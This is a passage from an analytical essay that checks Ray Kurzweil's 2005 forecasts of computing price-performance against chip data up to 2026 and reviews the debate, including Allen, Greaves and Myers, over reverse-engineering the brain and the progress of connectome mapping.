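M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and α the steepness. The growth rate depends on how much growth has taken place and how much remains. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. By the time the two curves differ by 15 percent, growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling and only about a sevenfold increase remains. Modis's example is cumulative oil production in the United States, which looked exponential for most of a century and began to depart from that path after 1951.

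A good exponential fit is weak evidence that growth will stay exponential. Kurzweil prints R², a measure of how closely a line tracks the data, on many of his charts. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, replies that a steep line and a nearly flat one can both have a perfect correlation, so a high R² proves little. He is right that a high R² doesn't rule out other curves, since the early part of an S-curve would score just as well. But his example is somewhat unfair, because a fitting procedure would not choose a line with the wrong slope.

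Modis also has an explanation for the double exponential. Kurzweil gets it by dividing processor performance by price, and Modis treats performance as a rising S-curve and price as a falling one. If the price held steady and then started to drop, the ratio would bend upwards on a logarithmic scale until the price was falling at a constant rate. This is a possible explanation, but Modis doesn't test it by fitting the two curves to the data on Kurzweil's machines.

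Modis's attempt to locate the ceiling is less convincing. Kurzweil writes of a "knee", the point at which exponential growth begins to look explosive. Modis rightly says that an exponential has no such point, since its apparent position depends on the scale of the graph, but he still measures the ceiling from it. In 2006 he concluded from the histories of oil, population and transistors that the ceiling is less than a hundred times as high as the knee, and in 2012 he lowered this to at most 14 times.

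The rule allows almost any ceiling, depending on where one puts the knee. For supercomputers he puts it in 2045 and gets a ceiling of about 10^25 FLOP/s. That is a billion times Kurzweil's figure for the brain, so it would not prevent brain-equivalent hardware. If he had put the knee in 2006, when Blue Gene/L ran at 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the ceiling would have been below 3 × 10^16, which the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has since passed more than tenfold.

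#### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agrees that each computing technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new one takes over as the old one levels off. He counts five so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, for example, transistors already had a market in portable radios. He argues that research money moves to possible successors as a technology nears its limits, and that a chain of S-curves can add up to continuing exponential growth.

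He applied this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. Such changes are one reason for caution about the law. In *The Pessimist*, Kling quotes the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who complains that people extend it "far beyond available empirical evidence". Kurzweil's curve measures computing speed per dollar, which also improves with better chip design, so it can keep rising after Moore's law ends. He expected the law to end before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to follow as the sixth technology.

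Modis answers that a chain of S-curves follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a final limit, but he doesn't expect computers to approach it until late in this century, well after the dates he forecasts. He has the stronger argument about the physics, since nothing known rules out a $1,000 machine with 10^16 cps, but that doesn't establish when anyone will build one.

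Successor technologies have appeared before, but the record is short. All four changes took place within about three decades, between the relay machines of around 1940 and the integrated circuits of the 1960s. Molecular computing did not arrive on schedule, and computers in 2026 still run on silicon chips. But when heat stopped clock speeds from rising in the mid-2000s, as Coyle and Hampton describe, manufacturers kept improving performance by putting several processors on each chip.

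A successor technology may also arrive late. Nordhaus's record shows a slow decade from 1975 to 1985, when price-performance doubled only about three times. This fits Kurzweil's picture of one technology levelling off before the next gets going, although Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Kurzweil's formula requires more than nine doublings between 2005 and 2015, so another decade that slow would have delayed his date for 10^16 by about six years, even if growth then followed the formula again.

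## What $1,000 of computing bought by 2026

Kurzweil's 2005 formula implied that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, equal to his estimate for the human brain at the time. According to his later data, $1,000 bought a little over 10^14 that year, about one eightieth as much. That slightly exceeds the lower brain estimate he adopted in 2024.

### Kurzweil's updated series

In a June 2024 interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil put the latest point on his chart at 135 billion calculations per second per constant dollar, which is 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. In a TED talk that NAB Amplify quotes, he gave 130 billion for a Google computer and half a trillion, which is 5 × 10^14 for $1,000, for a chip that Nvidia had just announced.

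The 2024 book supports the lower number, because Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959, when a DEC PDP-1 did about 100,000 operations per second. That machine sold for around $120,000, or $1.25 million in 2023 dollars, so a dollar bought 0.08 operations per second. Multiplying by 1.6 trillion gives 130 billion operations per second per dollar. The book's chart stops in 2023, before the Nvidia chip.

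In interviews, Kurzweil mixes up two figures for the calculations per second that a dollar buys, half a trillion and 135 billion. He starts the series in 1939 at 0.000007 and says it has risen 75 quadrillionfold. That multiple is about right for half a trillion, the figure he pairs it with in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of the book. On Science Friday he paired it with 135 billion, for which the correct multiple is about 19 quadrillion. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, the New Republic's review of the book, gives 20 quadrillion.

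In both the interview and the talk, he also said that human-level AI needs about a trillion calculations per second. Taken literally, that is a hundredth of his 2024 estimate for the brain. He may have meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar, the unit his chart uses, which would be 10^15 for $1,000.

*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the 2005 book's twentieth anniversary, also finds that Kurzweil's own data fell two orders of magnitude short in 2023. Adjusting for inflation only cuts the shortfall from a factor of 80 to about 50, since $1,000 in 2005 was worth about $1,560 in 2023.

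Slower growth explains most of the shortfall. According to the 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation, which is one doubling every sixteen months. The formula required a 220,000-fold rise over the same period, or one doubling a year. The formula's figure for 2005 was already too high, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.5.

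Kurzweil's 2005 formula has a shrinking doubling time, which makes the line bend upwards on a logarithmic graph. He now describes a constant doubling time, having told Science Friday that the trend is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". The multiples he gives for growth since 1959 average out to a doubling every nineteen months, so progress since 2005 has been a little faster than the long-run average but much slower than the formula predicted.

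The forecast's error looks smaller when measured in years. The formula reaches 1.35 × 10^14 at the start of 2017, so the 2023 hardware was about six years behind the forecast.

At 135 billion cps per dollar, matching the brain's computing capacity costs $74,000 using Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of 10^16 cps, or $740 using his 2024 estimate of 10^14. At half a trillion cps per dollar, it costs $20,000 or $200. Kurzweil based the forecast on 10^16, so it is fairly judged to have failed. A reader who prefers 10^14 can reasonably say that brain-equivalent hardware arrived at the $1,000 price within a few years of 2020.

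### What counts as a calculation

The formula was for general-purpose computers that a buyer owns, but the new figures are for chips that Google and Nvidia designed for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Kurzweil counted on this kind of special-purpose hardware to bring the date forward to 2020. Even with these chips, $1,000 did not buy 10^16 calculations per second.

According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the last machine in the 2024 book's appendix is Google's TPU v5e. Google rented out these chips in 2023 but did not sell them.

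A chip's speed also depends on the number format. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits (Our World in Data, *GPU computational performance per dollar*, 2025), whereas a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Recent Nvidia chips can double their peak speed again by skipping zeros, if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero.

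Kurzweil's half a trillion probably depends on both of these gains. Nvidia's GB200 performs about 270 billion 4-bit operations per second per dollar at the prices that the research group Epoch AI uses. Skipping zeros would raise that to 540 billion, close to his number. At 16 bits and without skipping zeros, it performs about 67 billion.

A series that switches to shorter number formats over time will show faster progress than one that keeps to a single format. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) make this objection to "Huang's law", a claim, named after Nvidia's chief executive, about the speed of AI chips. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, they say that mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4 nearly doubles the estimated rate. The gain from shorter formats is also limited, because only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1.

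Low precision may still be suitable for comparisons with the brain. The measurements of rat synapses gave fewer than five bits for the strength of each one, so storing it as a 32-bit number would waste most of the bits. A check of Kurzweil's price curve should use a format close to what computers used in 2005, but a 4-bit or 8-bit format is defensible for judging whether a machine can do a brain's work.

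### Independent measurements

Epoch AI avoids the format problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so the result doesn't change when a chip trades precision for speed. It then divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. The latest series, in constant dollars, covers 24 kinds of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025.

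Price-performance rose by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then close to 100 percent a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Three years of such uneven growth could easily be a poor guide, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, a doubling about every 1.7 years.

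At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second at 16 bits, 1.8 × 10^14 at 8 bits and 3.5 × 10^14 at 4 bits. The cheapest chip in the data, Google's TPU v6e, provides two and a half times as many operations per dollar, partly because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes a large profit.

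Del Sozzo and colleagues found slower growth over a longer period. They fitted exponential trends to data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Speed per dollar rose by 40.8 percent a year at 16 bits and 31.3 percent at 32 bits, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. They did not adjust for inflation, so the rates in constant dollars would be slightly higher. Part of the growth came from a single design change, the addition of circuits for matrix arithmetic from 2017 onwards.

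In an earlier study, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years for all GPUs and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. AI Impacts reports Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that computers' instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years in previous decades, or doubled every 1.7 years.

None of these measurements shows a doubling time of less than a year. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, nevertheless defends Kurzweil's curve. It updates the plot through 2023, finds the trend from 1900 essentially unbroken, and argues that doubling times of two to three years are poor predictors. But a shortfall of a factor of 50 or 100 is easy to overlook on a chart that covers so many orders of magnitude. The last few years of the curve matter more than its overall shape for forecasting when $1,000 will buy a particular speed.

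### One graphics card, five answers

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. The table shows its peak speeds per $1,000, based on Nvidia's specifications.

| Number format | Peak operations per second | For $1,000 | Share of 10^16 | Share of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.05 × 10^14 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 0.5% | 52% |
| 16-bit | 4.2 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 2% | 210% |
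| 8-bit | 8.4 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 4% | 420% |
| 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 8.4 × 10^14 | 8% | 840% |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3.4 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 17% | 1,700% |

The card falls short of Kurzweil's 2005 figure in every format, and meets the 2024 figure in every format except 32-bit. Reaching 10^16 calculations per second takes 12 cards at 8 bits, for about $24,000, or 95 cards at 32 bits, for $190,000. These totals use the list price, though many shops have charged more, and leave out the computers needed to hold the cards.

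The previous model, the RTX 4090, cost $1,600. For each $1,000, it offered 5.2 × 10^13 operations per second at 32 bits and 4.1 × 10^14 at 8 bits, almost exactly the same as its successor. Nearly all of the successor's gain in speed per dollar came from its new 4-bit format.

Programs also rarely reach peak speed. A program that runs at 40 percent of the card's peak speed at 8 bits gets 1.7 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000, which still meets the 2024 figure. At 16 bits it gets about 8 × 10^13, which falls short. AI Impacts suspects that the ratio of actual to peak speed stays roughly constant over time. If so, using peak speeds overstates every machine's performance but has little effect on the measured trend.

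Kurzweil's forecast was about a machine that costs $1,000 and keeps running, but $1,000 can also rent faster hardware for a limited time. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips perform about 10^16 operations per second at 16 bits, which matches his estimate for the brain. Each chip cost about $26,000 in 2025, or about $1 an hour spread over three years. Even at five times that hourly rate, $1,000 would rent all ten for 20 hours.

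Cloud computing used to be much worse value. An older AI Impacts estimate put its cost at 100 to 1,000 times that of getting the same speed from a GPU used for three years.

### The supercomputer forecast

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. In chapter 3 he expected them to reach 10^16 cps early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in November 2011, with 1.05 × 10^16 FLOP/s on the standard benchmark. The benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, so low precision did not inflate the result. His more optimistic date in chapter 1, the end of the 2000s, was about two years too early. By November 2024 the fastest machine, El Capitan in the United States, ran at 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to *Computer performance by orders of magnitude*. That is 172 times Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for the brain.

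This success is weak evidence about the price curve, since a government can get a faster supercomputer by spending more. The K computer cost over $1 billion to build, so $1,000 bought only about 10^10 FLOP/s.

### Moving data

All the comparisons so far count only arithmetic, but a processor also has to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other processors. On large problems, these transfers can take longer than the calculations. The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so to reach its peak speed at 8 bits it must perform some 470 operations for every byte it reads. A program that uses each number only once will leave most of the card idle.

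The brain may face a similar limit. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, published in 2015, compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS). The measure comes from a benchmark in which a computer searches a large random network and has to follow every link, or edge. In a brain the links are synapses, and a signal that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge:

1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 signals per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

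The best computer of the time, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10^13 traversed edges per second (TEPS), just above the bottom of the estimated range for the brain. AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. It guessed that TEPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost below $100 an hour some time between 2022 and 2028.

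AI Impacts argues that communication is a likely bottleneck in the brain because axons make up a good part of the brain's mass and sending signals along them takes at least a tenth of its energy. Evolution would presumably have reduced both if the brain could manage with less communication. Communication is also easier to measure than computation, since researchers can count the pulses that neurons send over long distances, whereas nobody knows how many calculations a neuron performs.

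The comparison has weak points, most of which AI Impacts acknowledges. It leaves out any signalling inside neurons and assumes that a pulse carries no more information than one step of the benchmark. The benchmark's networks have about 32 links per node, while a neuron has several thousand. More importantly for Kurzweil's forecast, the estimate is for a machine that passes on every signal in the brain, which is closer to neuron-level simulation than to the functional simulation that 10^16 describes. A functional simulation might need far less communication, or a different kind.

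Still, memory speed is worth worrying about because it has improved so slowly for the money. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory) that a dollar buys rose by only 4.6 to 7.8 percent a year, depending on the type of memory. At those rates it doubles every 9 to 15 years. Manufacturers did build much faster memory, but higher prices offset most of the improvement.

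How much this matters depends on which of Kurzweil's theories one tries to run. The 2012 theory needs 9 × 10^13 cps and about 20 GB of memory, read a hundred times a second. One $2,000 RTX 5090 nearly meets these requirements. It has 32 GB of memory, enough arithmetic speed even at 32 bits, and 90 percent of the required memory read rate. The 2005 figures call for 1.25 TB. If the program had to keep all of that in fast memory, it would fill 39 of these cards, which list for about $78,000 in total.

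### When $1,000 will buy 10^16

The table extends each measured trend from Epoch's average for the end of 2025. At that point, $1,000 bought 9 × 10^13 operations per second at 16 bits, nearly seven doublings short of Kurzweil's 10^16. At 4 bits, the gap was just under five doublings.

| Trend | Doubling time (years) | 10^16 at 16 bits | 10^16 at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's series, 2005–2023 | 1.33 | 2035 | 2032 |
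| Epoch AI, all AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 2037 | 2034 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed | 2.03 | 2039 | 2035 |
| Epoch AI's earlier study, machine-learning GPUs | 2.07 | 2040 | 2036 |
| Epoch AI's earlier study, all GPUs | 2.46 | 2042 | 2037 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit speed | 2.55 | 2043 | 2038 |

Depending on the trend and the number format, $1,000 of computing reaches 10^16 calculations per second between 9 and 20 years after the formula's date of 2023. Epoch's latest rate is probably the best guide, since it is based on what buyers actually spent and doesn't count a switch to shorter number formats as progress. Its uncertainty range at 16 bits is 2035 to 2041. All the dates assume that prices in 2026 followed the trend, which is doubtful because memory prices have risen.

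*Halfway to the Singularity* gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which $1,000 will most likely buy 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second in 2045. Reaching that range from 10^14 in 2023 implies a doubling time of at least 3.3 years, longer than in any of the measured trends in arithmetic speed. This forecast would be reasonable only if progress slowed markedly or memory bandwidth turned out to be the real limit.

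## From hardware to software: the case for 2029 and its critics

Kurzweil allowed programmers about nine years after the hardware arrived to finish learning from the brain how to write the software. His forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, which he backed with a bet, therefore depends on how fast neuroscience advances.

### From scans to software

Chapter 4 of the 2005 book gives the argument, and AI Impacts has reconstructed its core. The version below adds the last two steps to that reconstruction.

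1. The tools for observing brains improve exponentially. Scanners that work from outside the skull double their resolution about every twelve months, measured by volume.
2. Databases of brain scans and models also double in size about once a year.
3. Researchers turn new data into working models with little delay.
4. In the 2020s they therefore have the data and the computers to model every region of the brain.
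5. Programmers combine the methods they find there with existing AI techniques and run the result on hardware faster than a brain.

In 2005 no instrument could follow single neurons throughout a living human brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood, divided the brain into blocks one to three millimetres wide, each holding tens of thousands of neurons or more. Magnetoencephalography, which picks up the magnetic fields that neurons produce, could time events to a thousandth of a second but place them only to within about a centimetre. Scientists could see far more detail in a dead brain, because they could slice it. Kurzweil mentions a scanner at Texas A&M University that could image a whole mouse brain in a month at a resolution of 250 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

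Kurzweil counted on nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, to see that much in a living brain. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, observe the neurons up close and report over a wireless network. He called it conservative to expect them in the 2020s. His confidence that researchers would have data on every region depended largely on these machines, which was a weakness because nobody had built anything like them.

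He had better reasons for the third step. A region may have billions of neurons, but they belong to a few types and their wiring repeats, so researchers can learn the pattern and ignore most individual connections. A region can also be simpler to describe than its cells. Describing the physics of one transistor requires complicated equations, but a few formulas can describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers.

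One of his examples is the work of Ted Berger at the University of Southern California. Berger's team stimulated slices of rat hippocampus with electrical signals millions of times, recorded which output followed each input, and put a mathematical model of the relationship on a chip. They planned to disable the same part of the hippocampus in live animals and see whether the chip restored the animals' memory. A chip like this might replace damaged tissue, but a record of inputs and outputs doesn't explain how the tissue works. Kurzweil wanted programmers to understand the brain's methods well enough to reuse them.

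Going from a couple of dozen modelled regions in 2005 to several hundred takes about four doublings. Over twenty years, that is one every five years, much slower than the yearly doubling of the data. This would leave a comfortable margin if all regions were equally hard to model, but Kurzweil's own survey suggests they aren't. In the visual system, researchers had preliminary models of two areas and still had 36 to go. He also describes spindle cells, about 80,000 large neurons that seem to handle emotions such as love and anger. He expects them to be difficult to reverse engineer until scientists have better models of the many regions they connect to.

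### Progress without a unit

AI Impacts found a gap in this argument. Kurzweil says that the understanding needed for software will grow fast, but he never compares its growth with that of hardware or measures it in years. In his account, scanner resolution and database size double every year, but understanding has no unit, so nobody can say how many doublings of data it takes to get from a few dozen modelled brain regions to a mind. He hasn't shown that the software will take ten years longer than the hardware rather than thirty.

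Kurzweil does put numbers on other kinds of software progress in chapter 9, where he answers the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier's complaint that the software in his forecast arrives like a "deus ex machina". From his own forty years of programming, Kurzweil estimates that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years. Between 2005 and 2029, it would double four times, increasing by a factor of 16. Hardware that doubled every year would improve by a factor of 16 million over the same period.

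Some algorithms improved much faster. For one representative problem in physics and engineering, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 300,000 between 1945 and 1985, an efficiency gain of 38 percent a year. But people already knew how to solve that problem. Speech recognition is a more relevant example because it is a human ability. In 1985 a $5,000 package recognised a thousand words, with pauses between them, and in 2000 a $50 package recognised a hundred thousand in continuous speech. However, most of that progress came from statistical models trained on recordings, and little came from scans of the brain.

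Kurzweil adds that he doesn't rely on algorithms becoming more efficient, since faster hardware can make up for inefficient programs. That is reasonable once a program exists, but faster hardware doesn't help with writing one.

### The complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, is the best-known attack on this part of the forecast. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute in Seattle, and Greaves was his colleague. They argued against 2045 as the date of the Singularity, but their case is even stronger against human-level AI in 2029.

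Allen and Greaves doubted that hardware trends would last, but most of their argument was about software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes three possible routes. Researchers can work out scientifically how the brain thinks, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

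Allen and Greaves's main reason is what they call the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and have to keep extending their theories, so each advance is harder than the last. Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, by contrast, each advance makes the next one easier. Allen and Greaves also thought that progress in neuroscience came in jumps whose timing nobody could predict. One of their examples is the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after repeated use.

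They rejected the second route, copying, with a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. A wiring diagram of the brain would have the same limitation.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book to respond to such criticisms, including the claim that software was "stuck in the mud".

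The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints Kurzweil's main points. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics. He argued that technology as a whole follows a steady path even though individual projects are unpredictable, just as the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

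The comparison with a gas works better for hardware than for neuroscience. Kurzweil limits it to "basic measures of price-performance and capacity", which covers the cost of a processor and perhaps the resolution of a scanner. The pressure of a gas is predictable because it averages the effects of an enormous number of similar molecules. Understanding the brain may depend on a few very different discoveries, and nobody has a measure of that understanding to plot over time.

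The complexity brake has the same problem. AI Impacts points out that Allen argues for it without giving rates. We can't work out whether a goal will be reached by a particular date just from knowing that progress is slow and there is far to go. The chip industry's problems also became harder over time, and it kept going by spending more. How much such a brake slows progress depends on how fast the effort grows.

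Kurzweil had already replied to a more extreme version of this objection in 2005. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had wondered whether human intelligence might fall just short of what it takes to understand itself. Kurzweil answered that this would matter only if people had to hold the whole model in their heads, and computers can hold it for them. This is a good answer to Hofstadter, but researchers still have to work out which model is correct.

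In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil also said that he wanted "biologically inspired methods" that could speed up AI, rather than to simulate a brain from the bottom up without knowing what its parts do. He added that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. If AI can advance without the brain's methods, slow progress in neuroscience doesn't rule out 2029, but the growth of brain data, the main evidence in chapter 4, doesn't support that date very well either.

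### The genome as a limit on the design

Kurzweil also accused Allen of treating every structure and circuit in the brain as unique. In the reply reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he said that such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to describe, far more than the genome holds. He had already used this argument from the genome against Anthony Bell.

He had used the same argument the year before, with a calculation that went further than the book.

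- The human genome has three billion base pairs. Each carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
- Removing repetition compresses this to about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
- At 25 bytes a line, this is a million lines of code.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, objected that the genome holds molecular tools and rules for when cells use them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape during development, as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Myers compared the genome to data and development to the program.

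Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB acts on complexes of other proteins to help control how cells multiply. Biologists couldn't learn this from its sequence, so they had to change the activity of one protein and measure the effect on the others. Myers expected that in 2020 it would still be impossible to feed an unknown sequence into a computer and get a complete account of what the protein does.

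Kurzweil replied that Myers had misunderstood him (quoted in Myers, 2010, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*). He said that his forecast for the brain was two decades, not one, and that he wasn't proposing to derive the brain from the genome. In his view, the genome showed only that a comparable system wouldn't need trillions of lines of code. He also cited the repeated modules of the cerebellum and the cortex as evidence.

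Kurzweil is right on the narrow point that a fertilised egg and its surroundings must contain all the information needed to specify a working brain, because an egg in a womb reliably grows into a baby with one. The egg contains more than DNA, and Kurzweil allows for this in the book by counting the molecules that read and control the genes, which he thinks add little information.

But the genome is compact only because it doesn't have to specify the chemistry that builds a brain. Inside a cell, proteins fold and attach to other molecules without further instructions. A computer that started from the same 25 million bytes would have to calculate this chemistry for billions of cells over months of growth. Programmers could avoid that by writing the finished brain's functions directly, as Kurzweil intended, but that program might be far longer than the genome.

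The small size of the genome makes it unlikely that the brain's basic design is too big for people to handle, which is a fair answer to someone who thinks it needs trillions of lines of code. But the genome's size can't be used to predict when people will understand that design, because a short program can still be very hard to find. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and no computer can find it by trying every possibility.

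Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that supercomputers expected at about that time should be able to simulate how a protein folds, but Myers noted in 2010 that the problem was still unsolved. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single proteins' shapes by learning from known structures instead of simulating the folding process. But a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything it does, so Myers's prediction for 2020 held.

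In his second article, Myers also compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that all the software that runs on it must be simple. This is less convincing than his first objection, because a newborn brain gets its later content through experience, and a machine can learn from experience too, as Kurzweil told Allen. Myers also stressed that each pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, is unique and that the differences matter. But Kurzweil's account already includes random variation between copies of a module. If the differences are random at first and learning then shapes them, a machine can produce differences of its own.

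His stronger point was that Kurzweil gave no figure for how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post that finds some merit on each side, agrees that Kurzweil didn't quantify how much of the brain people understood.

### What neuroscientists had mapped by 2026

Neuroscientists have since made enough progress to test the argument. A connectome is a map of all the connections between the neurons in a brain, or part of one. To make one, researchers cut tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each fibre from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

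The first complete connectome, published in 1986, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The FlyWire consortium published one of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. In 2025 the MICrONS project, which the Allen Institute helped lead, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about half a billion synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that block while the mouse watched videos. A whole mouse brain is more than 400 times as large as the block.

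The table uses neuron counts and volumes from *Research Report*, a page on the website of a 2025 review of brain emulation. (Emulation here means a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain, so it asks for more than functional simulation.)

| Animal | Neurons | Largest connectome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain |
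| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 cubic millimetre, out of 420–460 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1 cubic millimetre, or a millionth of the brain |

Mapping a whole mouse brain had seemed closer in 2005, when Kurzweil wrote that scans at 200 nanometres were approaching the resolution needed for full reverse engineering. But the voxels in the MICrONS images measure about 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres, so 12,500 of them fit in a cube 200 nanometres wide. The Texas A&M scanner was fast because it didn't capture most of the detail that shows which neuron connects to which.

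Cost is now a large obstacle. According to a 2023 report by the research charity Wellcome, cited in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, mapping a mouse connectome would require twenty electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. For the cubic millimetre of human cortex, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 150 million people. But better AI software is quickly reducing this work, so the estimate describes past methods more than future ones.

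### From wiring to behaviour

In Kurzweil's third step, models follow soon after data. The roundworm counts against this. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years. Yet according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), computer models of the worm reproduce only specific behaviours. This fits what Allen and Greaves wrote about the bird. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it reveals much less about how strongly each connection acts or which chemicals change its effect. Most connectomes still lack detailed information about the molecules involved.

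The fruit fly is a better case. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the review, and his colleagues modelled the fly's entire brain from its connectome and published the model at the same time as the map. They gave the neurons the same simple rules and added predictions of which chemical each one releases. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. This supports Kurzweil's view that researchers can leave out most of a neuron's chemistry and still capture what a circuit does. However, they had to check each circuit against real flies, and they tested only a few behaviours.

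Simulations of larger brains have advanced faster than knowledge of how those brains work. The mouse cortex model that ran on Fugaku simulated a resting state, according to the Allen Institute, so it received no visual input and performed no task. The run showed that the hardware can handle the model, but it did not test whether the model would process an image as a mouse does.

Max Schons, who led the review, and his co-authors think the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares twelve landmark simulations and finds that they represent the wiring well but that researchers have rarely tested them against behaviour. Recording is a particular problem because no method has captured every pulse from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In small transparent animals,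 scientists can watch most of the brain using a fluorescent protein, but its glow changes too slowly to separate individual pulses.

The gap between mapping and recording is also growing, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. Neuroscientists can map ever larger pieces of tissue but can record activity across much less of it, so they need ways to infer what a neuron does from its shape and molecules. Schons and his colleagues recommend developing these methods on animals with fewer than a million neurons, where a complete set of data is within reach. They think faithful emulation of such brains is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

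Nothing like Kurzweil's nanobots existed by 2026. The best recordings of single neurons still came from electrodes or microscopes, usually in animals whose skulls the researchers had opened.

### Was the yearly doubling real?

Other researchers have measured progress in the tools for recording neurons, though neither Kurzweil nor his critics measured progress in understanding the brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that scientists can record about 100 times as many neurons at once in small animals as they could 25 years ago, a doubling every 3.8 years. Progress was slower with electrodes alone. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated in 2011, the year of the exchange with Allen, that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s.

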